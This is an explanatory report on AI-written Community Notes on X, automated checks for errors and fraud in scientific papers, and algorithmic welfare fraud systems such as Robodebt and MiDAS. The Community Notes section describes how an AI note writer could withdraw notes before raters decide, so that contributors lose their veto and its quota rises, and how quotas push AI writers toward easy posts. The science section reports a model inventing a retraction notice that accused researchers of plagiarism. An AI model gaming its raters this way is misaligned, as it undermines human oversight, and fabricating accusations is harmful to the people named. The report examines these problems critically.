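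Contributors can see a draft note before they approve it, so a draft can spread even if they never do. In October 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that falsely said a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that the account was then the programme's most prolific contributor.

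Withdrawal also weakens the contributors' veto. Human writers can delete their own notes too, but the Community Writer does it constantly and writes two-fifths of all proposed notes. If it withdraws a note after three ratings, later raters have no chance to judge it. Early withdrawal can also raise the daily limit. Withdrawn notes still count towards the total in the hit rate, according to Miller and colleagues, but a note withdrawn before raters settle on Not Helpful isn't subtracted in the numerator. In the earlier example, withdrawing all five rejected notes in time would raise the hit rate from (15 − 5)/100 to 15/100, and the limit from 50 notes a day to 200. Any AI writer that qualifies for real-time ratings could benefit from this.

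In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, an experiment in which Grok writes a draft and revises it using contributors' suggestions. Only people with "top writer" status could start one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. They found that contributors' suggestions improved the notes and that the final versions scored better than the first drafts.

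The model still selected which suggestions to use. It adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. About a fifth of all suggestions concerned whether the post needed a note at all, and De and colleagues found that the model rarely acted on these.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes achieved Helpful status and so reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The median collaborative note had just five raters, even when De and colleagues counted the raters of every version. X treats each revision as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Even so, these notes may be filling a gap, since 77% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

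### Training a writer to predict approval

Contributors also influence the Community Writer indirectly, because X trains its models on their past ratings. This helps if raters dislike sarcasm and weak sources, since the writer will learn to avoid both. But it learns to write notes that raters approve of, and raters can reject an accurate note.

In the Harlow Bay example, raters approved the note that cited the water company but deadlocked over the equally accurate one that cited the university. A model trained on many outcomes like these would learn to cite the company. Contributors could then approve the university's evidence only if somebody else wrote a note about it.

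Choosing which posts get notes raises a similar difficulty. X trains the Notable Post Model on whether each post received a Helpful note, so a harmless joke gets the same label as a false rumour that left raters deadlocked. The false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral election would be labelled as not worth a note, because none of the about fifty notes written to correct it was rated Helpful. DiResta was able to count those notes because deadlocked notes stay on the public record, but if the software skips a post, there is no note to count.

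The Community Writer's decisions to skip posts could become self-reinforcing. Its training labels include Helpful notes from every source, and it now writes more than half of those notes. When it skips a post, the post is less likely to get a Helpful note, and the lack of one may count in the next round of training as evidence that skipping the post was right.

So far, AI writers have continued to write notes on political posts. R Street found that 15.8% of their political notes reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The figure covers only the posts that the AI writers chose, so it can't show which political falsehoods they didn't address.

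### Do AI notes do better than human notes?

R Street examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by AI accounts. The AI notes did better than the rest on both of R Street's main measures. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) ran its own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes reached Helpful status less often than the human notes.

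| Share of notes that reached Helpful status | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street, decided notes only | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, decided notes only | 92% | 81% |

The last row is a calculation from Li and Bakker's published rates. Their AI writer did worse than people when all notes are counted, but better when only decided notes are counted. Decided notes exclude those on which raters deadlocked and those that too few people rated. R Street's figure of 88.8% therefore doesn't mean that raters would approve 88.8% of AI notes if they rated them all.

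Much of the gap R Street found between AI and human notes probably comes from the choice of posts. Human notes reached Helpful status 8.9% of the time in R Street's data, but 18.0% of the time on the posts that Li and Bakker's software had selected. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different months and filter notes differently, but it suggests that human notes succeed about twice as often on the kinds of posts that AI writers choose. AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned, and their quota gives them an incentive to pick posts where a note is likely to succeed. R Street also found that AI writers marked the post as misleading in every note, while 18% of human notes didn't. It attributed this to a limit in the API, although X's developer documentation lists a "not misleading" option.

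Deleting notes can distort the rates further. The writer with 15 Helpful and 5 Not Helpful notes has a success rate of 75% among decided notes. If it had withdrawn those five before raters decided, its rate would be 100%, though its notes would be no better. DiResta and Mantzarlis included withdrawn notes in their count and found that about 9% of all notes from X's accounts reached Helpful status. Other leading AI writers did about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers did better.

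AI writers are at a disadvantage because their notes often appear later than human ones. In Li and Bakker's study, when a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one, partly because the AI writer had to wait until enough users had questioned the post. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51, and X's formula keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

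Li and Bakker also analysed individual ratings, on a scale from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful). AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. This difference matters because a note needs support from both sides.

They then recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes, but the difference in how many reached Helpful status could easily have been due to chance. When people rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. By the raters' standards, the AI writer was at least as good as the human writers, and perhaps a little better. Neither study tested whether the notes were accurate.

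Both studies found that raters were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Checking a fact is often easier for these systems than deciding whether anyone has been misled. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes adding stricter filters to an independent AI writer after it produced too many poor notes.

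### An outsider's election bot

DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterm elections. It watches for requests about US elections, and several language models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. Unlike the Community Writer, it submits a note only after a person approves it. DiResta does this herself because the system is still unreliable. Her review gives her control over which posts get notes and how the notes are worded, but she couldn't review the 1,400 or so notes that X's accounts submit each day.

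DiResta's experience supports the complaint that X's writer has an advantage. She says officials often explain an incident in a post on X or Facebook that people can read but her bot can't necessarily retrieve. The bot could search X if she paid for access. State and local government websites also frequently block automated visitors. The bot often has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already said in public.

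DiResta's bot therefore depends on the judgement of journalists, who establish what happened, and of contributors, who decide whether the public sees the correction. R Street found that AI writers in general depend on people in a similar way, often citing Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. If more fact-checking organisations close, these systems will have less to cite, especially about local rumours that no national newsroom has investigated.

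## What counts as an error or as fraud in a scientific paper?

Peer reviewers, the experts who read a manuscript before a journal accepts it, miss many mistakes. Software can now search for those mistakes in thousands of published papers at a time. How many it finds depends on what its developers count as a mistake. Some tools also look for signs of fraud.

### Four kinds of finding

A slip is a wrong number, label or reference that leaves the paper's conclusions intact. A substantive error could change a result or the way readers interpret it. A reproduction fails when someone repeats an analysis on the same data and gets a different answer. The original may have been wrong, but a missing file or newer software can also cause the difference. US federal rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error.

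| Finding | Evidence it needs | Who can declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The paper itself | The authors or any careful reader |
| Substantive error | The paper, and often an expert's view of the consequences | Authors and critics can argue for it, and the journal decides whether to correct or retract |
| Failed reproduction | The data, the code and a record of the attempt | Whoever made the attempt |
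| Misconduct | Evidence of what people did and knew | Usually the researcher's employer, sometimes a funder or government body |

Anyone can allege error or fraud in a paper, but only the journal can change the published version. A journal can retract a paper without finding anyone guilty of misconduct.

The damage an error does is a poor guide to whether it was deliberate. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a small trial of resistance training for depression in older adults. The trial's tables labelled standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so in a group of 16 it is a quarter as large. Researchers who combine trials often divide each treatment effect by the standard deviation, so the wrong label made this trial's effect look about four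 times its actual size. Of the 24 combined analyses that reported an effect for the trial, 19 gave an inflated value, which made the labelling mistake a substantive error for anyone who relied on those analyses.

### Statcheck and the 50,000 reports

The argument over automated error reports began in psychology with statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values. Suppose a paper reports a t statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.045. Those two numbers give p = 0.055, so statcheck flags an inconsistency. It classes the inconsistency as gross because the reported value is below 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance, and the recalculated value is not. If the paper had reported 0.07, the inconsistency would have been ordinary.

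For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used this kind of test had at least one inconsistency, and one in eight had a gross one, so either figure could be given as psychology's error rate.

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and posted a report on each to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. He wanted the field to benefit immediately, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. He argued in Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* that authors could fix their mistakes and readers could see them. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop complained that she had received an email saying people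 were discussing her paper, but found only a report that listed no errors.

The German Psychological Society's *DGP Letter* (2016) raised the more serious problem that statcheck could not handle corrected p-values. A researcher who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. A value of 0.02 becomes 0.06, and the program flags it as inconsistent. Someone who wrongly skipped the correction would pass. The society added that nobody could withdraw a PubPeer report if the flag turned out to be wrong, so nobody could control the damage to a researcher's reputation. According to the developers' *Statcheck response* (2016), it also objected that nobody knew how often statcheck was right. The society advised against using the program in articles or public posts.

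Hartgerink answered in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that statcheck "sometimes makes mistakes (as any program or human does)". He was already rescanning the papers with a newer version. The publisher PsychOpen has used statcheck in a less contentious way since early 2017, running it on every article it accepts and asking authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

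### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

Statcheck can read only statistics in one standard format, but language models can look for almost any kind of mistake. In December 2024, volunteers began testing how well they do this in the Black Spatula Project, named after a study of black plastic kitchen utensils in which an arithmetic error had made the flame retardants in the plastic look ten times as bad as they were. The volunteers soon found that a paper on dengue fever had grouped mild and severe cases wrongly, and reported the error to the author.

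If few papers contain an important error, most flags can be wrong, as with posts on social media. One of the project's supporters illustrated this with invented numbers on the blog amistrongeryet. A tool that caught half of the errors would flag 120 of 1,000 papers, 95 of them wrongly. A more cautious tool would catch fewer errors, but it would flag only about 16 papers, 15 of them correctly.

The first tool could still help authors with their own drafts, because reading five reports to find one real error takes little effort and harms nobody's reputation. The same post relays a suggestion to encourage authors to check their drafts by announcing that public report cards on new papers will start in six months, and letting authors use the tool in the meantime.

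YesNoError, a similar project that raised money through its own cryptocurrency, was less cautious about publication. Its website listed many suspected errors that no person had checked, and the project planned to let holders of the currency influence which papers it examined first.

### What "To Err Is Human" counted

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured how well a language model finds mistakes in published AI research. They looked for objective mistakes, those with a clear right-or-wrong answer, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid proof or a table that contradicts the text. They excluded judgements about novelty, importance and writing quality, as well as ordinary typos, but they counted typos in equations.

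Their checker uses GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in two stages. The model first lists possible mistakes. It then rechecks each one, discards those that look like false alarms, and marks any that are potentially substantive. A mistake is substantive if it could change some of the paper's results, alter the interpretation of its findings, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious.

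Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers from the journal TMLR and two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 2,481 papers (99.2%). More than half of the flags concerned mathematics. At NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. To rule out longer appendices as the cause, the researchers also ran the checker on only the first ten pages of each paper, and the average still rose.

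The flagged mistakes varied greatly in importance. One paper reported 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. In another, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

To estimate precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263, or 83%. The researchers had built the checker themselves, and the flagged papers' authors, who might have defended some of the disputed passages, did not take part in confirming the flags. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root sign and the checker flagged the formula as wrong.

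To estimate recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.4 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because natural mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

The human reviewers and the checker agreed less about which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 in common. They agreed on 225 of the 263, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.66. One paper, for example, assumed that multiplying two matrices of a certain type always gives another of the same type, which is false. The checker rated this mistake as minor, but the human reviewer rated it as substantive. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves about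 such cases.

The study supports very different headlines, depending on which definition of a mistake a reporter picks:

| What counts as a mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Anything the checker flagged | 99.2% of the 2,500 papers |
| Anything it flagged as potentially substantive | About 27% of the 2,500 papers |
| A flag that a person confirmed | 83% of the 316 flags |
| A confirmed flag that the person or the checker thought substantive | 32% of the 316 flags |
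| A confirmed flag that both thought substantive | 20% of the 316 flags |

The figure for repairs has the same problem. Bianchi and colleagues report in their abstract that the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, which is 157 of the 207 fixes it proposed. It proposed no fix for another 33 confirmed mistakes, so it correctly fixed 65% of the 240 it tried to fix.

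### Asking for "clear errors"

A developer can also leave the definition of an error to the model. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors" in the design or application of its methods. The prompt told the models not to mention anything they were unsure about. They still reported clear errors in 58% to almost 100% of articles, depending on the journal and the model.

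The results depended more on the model than on the journal. For the journal *Humanities*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS flagged clear errors in 58% of the articles it gave an answer on, and Google's Gemma 3 flagged them in 97%. Thelwall checked some of the claimed errors in 30 articles and found only two that were plausible and potentially important. The rest were wrong or minor, such as a missing decimal point. All three models tested were fairly small ones that anyone can download, so a leading model might do better. But an editor who relied on one of these three would have had grounds to reject most articles.

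Clearer instructions reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks reviewers' comments about papers. A language model splits each comment into separate statements, a cheaper model compares them with the paper, and the least plausible statement determines the comment's score. To test the system, the researchers needed to know which comments were wrong about the facts. A reviewer who complains that a paper lacks an experiment it contains has made a factual error, while one who demands an unreasonable extra experiment has made an error of judgement.

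Two of the researchers separately sorted 178 comments that experts had already judged incorrect. Both used written guidelines, including a rule for mixed cases, but they still labelled 38 comments differently. For 17 of these, one chose "factual" and the other chose "judgement", while the other 21 involved the label "unclear". Song and colleagues then used labels from GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, to decide what counted as a factual error in that part of the test, because its labels agreed with each annotator's slightly more than the annotators' labels agreed with each other.

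### Models against human reviewers

Newer language models find far more planted errors than human reviewers do. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed three clinical trial reports without knowing that the researchers had inserted methodological errors, such as faults in how participants were randomly assigned. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the test with 15 language models, which found 53% to 96%, according to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*.

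The models might have seen the 2008 papers in training, so the team also planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors planted in these newer trials, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a report on the Russian science site N+1. Two other Anthropic models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. These figures measure recall, the share of planted errors found. A model that criticised every sentence would find them all, so an editor would also need to know the number of false alarms.

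*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides some evidence on false alarms. King and Worthington took 134 reviews that paid experts had written of 124 draft papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. The authors rated most of the human reviews as high or very high in quality. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews without being told which were which, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. The AI reviews scored better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The study did not test whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

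Some models do this poorly. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into conference submissions and asked two older models to review the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and figures. A journal that adopts "AI review" could therefore get anything from a thorough check to almost none.

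A false alarm about an ordinary error is often quick to dismiss. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five of them, all real, including some theorems that were false as stated. He points out that if someone shows him why a lemma fails for n = 2, he can check the explanation in minutes, whereas certifying a whole paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

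### Papers that resemble fakes

Fraud is much harder to verify from the text. Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. They often reuse templates, changing only the name of a gene or a cancer. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise such writing from titles and abstracts alone. The model screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or almost 10%.

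The researchers trained the model to recognize fakes using 2,202 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database tags as paper-mill products. That tag records how the database's staff interpreted a publisher's retraction notice, and publishers investigate such cases in different ways. For comparison, the researchers used 2,202 papers they presumed genuine, which came from four prestigious journals, from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and from highly cited work in Taiwan.

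In the first test, the model caught 87% of the paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the comparison papers. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers really came from paper mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. That would be roughly 78,000 papers. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions:

| True share from paper mills | Sound papers wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be wrong |
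|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% (the second test) | About 9% |
| 10% | 4% (the first test) | About 30% |
| 3% (an earlier estimate for biology and medicine) | 4% | About 60% |

Even the 4% may be too low for ordinary papers. The comparison set contained few honest but formulaic studies from minor journals, which probably look more like paper-mill products than articles in *Cell* do.

This matters most for researchers in China. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned to recognise Chinese authors' English. They are partly reassured because Chinese papers made up 90% of the fakes that the model missed, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But the 90% covers only paper-mill papers, a large share of which came from Chinese institutions, while the 47% also covers the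 comparison papers, most of which came from elsewhere. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the model wrongly flags honest Chinese authors.

A paper can also resemble paper-mill work for innocent reasons. A mill may have copied an honest paper, or an honest researcher may have borrowed phrasing from a published fake. The model can't show which features led to a flag, and Scancar and colleagues call flagging "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". Proof has to come from other evidence, such as manipulated images or genetic reagents that could not have done what the paper claims. The model flagged about 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found problems with reagents or cell lines, which supports using it to decide where to look first.

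### Publish the flag or ask the author first?

The case for publishing quickly is that errors spread while journals deliberate. Jané and Mvududu founded Audit Clinical Evidence, which recalculates the statistics in published trials. One of its tests, GRIM, checks whether a reported mean is possible, since an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 20 people have whole-number depression scores, the mean can be 7.15 or 7.20 but not 7.18. The project applied this test and a related one for standard deviations to three articles on exercise for depression in patients with heart failure. Seven of the nine pairs of means and standard deviations in the main results were impossible. By then, 17 reviews and meta-analyses had cited the results.

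An impossible mean proves that a table is wrong, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be a typing mistake, a missing participant or invented data. In this case the auditors also found that the three articles appeared to describe overlapping parts of one trial, yet listed different ethics approval numbers. This discrepancy needs an explanation that only the authors or their institutions can give.

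Audit Clinical Evidence sends each report to the journal, publishes it with the code, and publicly logs its correspondence with the editors, so anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the journal has responded. But Jané and Mvududu describe no step in which a paper's authors can reply before the report is published. On its website, the project also counts 139 "research integrity violations" in its first two audits. It uses its own list of 27 categories, some of which cover minor issues, but many readers would take "violation" to mean misconduct.

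Flagging errors or fraud in papers can do harm even when the flags are correct. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes expect a full audit of the literature to uncover some fraud and many more routine errors. They warn that disinformation campaigns could exploit the findings, and that an anti-science group or a corporation might run the audit itself. They want scientists to lead such an audit rather than wait for someone else to.

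Language models can also invent an accusation. In Thelwall's main test, they wrongly described articles as retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers on full texts. But one of those answers included a detailed, made-up retraction notice in which a journal's editorial board falsely accused the researchers of copying text, equations and figures from earlier papers.

Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record linked to each paper, listing reported mistakes, whether anyone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them. This would meet the main complaint about the statcheck reports if rejected flags were clearly marked as such. The record suits errors that a critic can state precisely, because the author can then respond to the specific charge, for example by producing the data behind a mean alleged to be impossible or by defending the proof of a lemma alleged to be false.

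An author whose abstract only resembles a fake has no specific charge to answer, so publishing the flag would be unfair even with a right of reply. Three journals now use the cancer model on new submissions and don't publish its flags. They don't tell authors about them either, because paper mills would use the information to change their templates. Human editors make the decisions and reject a paper only after finding serious problems by other means. Keeping flags private prevents public false accusations, but an honest author never gets to explain the resemblance.

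## What counts as fraud in public benefits?

Fraud is only one of several reasons benefit payments go wrong. In the year to March 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion. It classed £6.8 billion of this as fraud, £2.0 billion as claimant error and £1.1 billion as its own or another public body's error, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Software often finds only a mismatch between two sets of records, which could come from any of these three causes.

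### Fraud, error and improper payment

The first three categories in the table come from DWP. The fourth is a term from US federal law.

| Category | What happened | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change | Yes |
| Claimant error | The same | No |
| Official error | The agency failed to act, acted late or assessed the claim wrongly | No |
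| Improper payment | The agency should not have made the payment, paid the wrong amount, or cannot show that the payment was right | No |

Improper payments include underpayments and payments with missing paperwork, so their total is not an estimate of fraud. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, cites an improper payment rate of 36% in the US government's pandemic unemployment programme and argues that even this figure understated taxpayers' losses. Criminals did target the programme, but the rate alone doesn't show how much they took.

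The line between claimant error and official error is also disputed. If a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes blames the claimant, even though its own records show the other benefit. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, has objected to this since 2018-19. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 because it failed to account for income from other benefits.

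An official error can leave a claimant in debt. From April 2015 to September 2025, DWP's guidance on averaging irregular earnings for Carer's Allowance did not match the law. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026), DWP will review more than 200,000 cases and may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. Dunton's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (2026) reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee wanted the department to do more about its staff's mistakes.

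### When suspicion counts as fraud

DWP estimates fraud by reviewing a random sample of claims (13,043 for 2025-26). Reviewers can class an overpayment as fraud if they suspect intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) therefore warns that the estimates "are not a measure of proven fraud".

People who stop responding after DWP contacts them about a review also count as fraudulent, and DWP ends their claims. Some probably stop because they know a review would expose them. Others may be ill or may not understand what DWP wants.

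Until recently, people in this position could return to Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, without a further check, and the assumed fraud stayed in the statistics. DWP now asks them for the missing evidence and removes the assumed fraud from the statistics if the evidence supports their claim. This change alone cut the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024-25 by £130 million. That is only about 2.5% of the total, so it doesn't discredit the estimate, but it is a lot of money to have assumed was fraud.

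A broad definition is defensible for estimating national losses, because leaving out everyone who avoids a review would miss some real fraud. It is much less suitable as evidence against a particular person. A model trained on labels based on this definition would learn to predict both who lies about their earnings and who doesn't answer letters.

The same problem arises if developers train a model on claims that were incorrect for any reason. The model then predicts whether a claim is incorrect, and an agency that calls its output a "fraud score" alleges intent that the training data do not support.

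### What a model learns from past investigations

Developers often take their examples of fraud from past investigations. DWP trained its first Universal Credit model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Such records contain the fraud that officials found, which depends on where they looked.

Suppose a city has 10,000 claimants in the north and 10,000 in the south, and 5% of the claims in each half are wrong. Officials distrust claimants in the north, so they investigate five times as many claims there, choosing claims at random within each half.

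| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
| Claims investigated | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong claims found | 50 | 10 |
| Found, as a share of all claims | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Found, as a share of investigated claims | 5% | 5% |

If the developers label every uninvestigated claim as correct, the model will rate northern claims as five times as risky as southern ones. The agency might then divide next year's 1,200 investigations in the same proportion. It would find another 50 wrong claims in the north and 10 in the south, which would appear to confirm the model. If it instead sent every investigator north, it would find 60 wrong claims there, and none of the south's 500 wrong claims would ever enter the data.

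The developers can avoid this mistake by training only on investigated claims, since 5% of those were wrong in each half. In practice, officials rarely choose at random whom to investigate, so an agency also needs to review some randomly chosen claims.

Random reviews don't help if investigators judge the two halves of the city differently. Suppose they call 40 of the 50 wrong northern claims fraud, but only 4 of the 10 southern ones, and call the rest honest mistakes. The recorded fraud rate among investigated claims is then 4% in the north and 2% in the south. A model that predicts these labels perfectly will rate northerners as twice as likely to commit fraud, even if northerners and southerners make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

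### Robodebt

Some of the worst failures involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. If someone didn't supply payslips, the agency spread the total evenly across the year and treated the result as their real fortnightly income.

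For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no earnings. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$13,000 of undeclared income during her time on benefits, when she actually earned nothing.

Under the earlier system, compliance officers could ask employers for wage records before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years before. Officials didn't need to establish intent, because people have to repay innocent overpayments too. But in December 2016 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, said on television that people with debts might end up in prison.

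In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

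A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at about A$565 million, though ministers had expected it to save billions.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to make findings of fraud. The system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013 and checked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it used averages, and it could spread a worker's quarterly earnings over every week of the quarter. Someone who had worked for only part of the quarter then appeared to have concealed some wages.

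MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency collected some debts by seizing wages and tax refunds.

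The state later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. Of the 40,195 cases that the software decided alone, about 85% were not fraud. Staff played some part in another 22,589 cases, and about 44% of those findings were wrong. In total, the agency wrongly accused people in roughly 44,000 cases. The lower error rate in the cases involving staff doesn't prove that staff prevented mistakes, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

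Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the agency for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials made most of the decisions themselves, but under a rule that carried severe penalties for small mistakes. Parents who received childcare benefits had to pay part of the cost. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. A parent who received €10,000 and could document only €1,000 of a €1,200 contribution might have to repay all €10,000 over a €200 gap.

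Officials could also record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which made the parent ineligible for an affordable payment plan. They applied this label to many people who had made ordinary mistakes or had trusted a dishonest childminding agency. In one investigation, they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same agency.

From 2013, the tax authority also used a model to score each application's risk of being incorrect, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations.

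Once the model had selected someone for extra scrutiny, the rule determined how much a mistake would cost them. The tax authority removed nationality from the model's inputs in 2018, but this could not help a parent who was €200 short. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the strict interpretation of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and held ministers, officials, legislators and judges responsible. The government resigned the following month. The state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 people as victims.

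### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, which scored new applications for social assistance. A city employee investigated applications with high scores. The model was supposed to predict whether an application was worth investigating, not whether the applicant was a fraudster. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its test results, and described the project in 2025.

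The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. They left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a model that let people see how each of its 15 inputs affected a score. When they compared results across groups, they found that the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Other inputs can indirectly reveal characteristics like nationality, and the past investigations may also have been biased.

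To correct this, the developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. The gap nearly disappeared in tests on old data. In 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation.

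The city abandoned the project later that year. Caseworkers still investigated and decided each application during the pilot, so nobody lost benefits automatically and the harm was mostly limited to unnecessary investigations. Before the trial began, an advisory council representing benefit recipients had urged the city to drop Smart Check.

The developers had balanced the error rates for one set of past applicants, but the correction did not carry over to new applicants. With only 1,600 applications, some of the new differences could be due to chance. But Amsterdam had said in advance what the model needed to achieve, and it stopped when the model fell short.

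### Universal Credit in 2026

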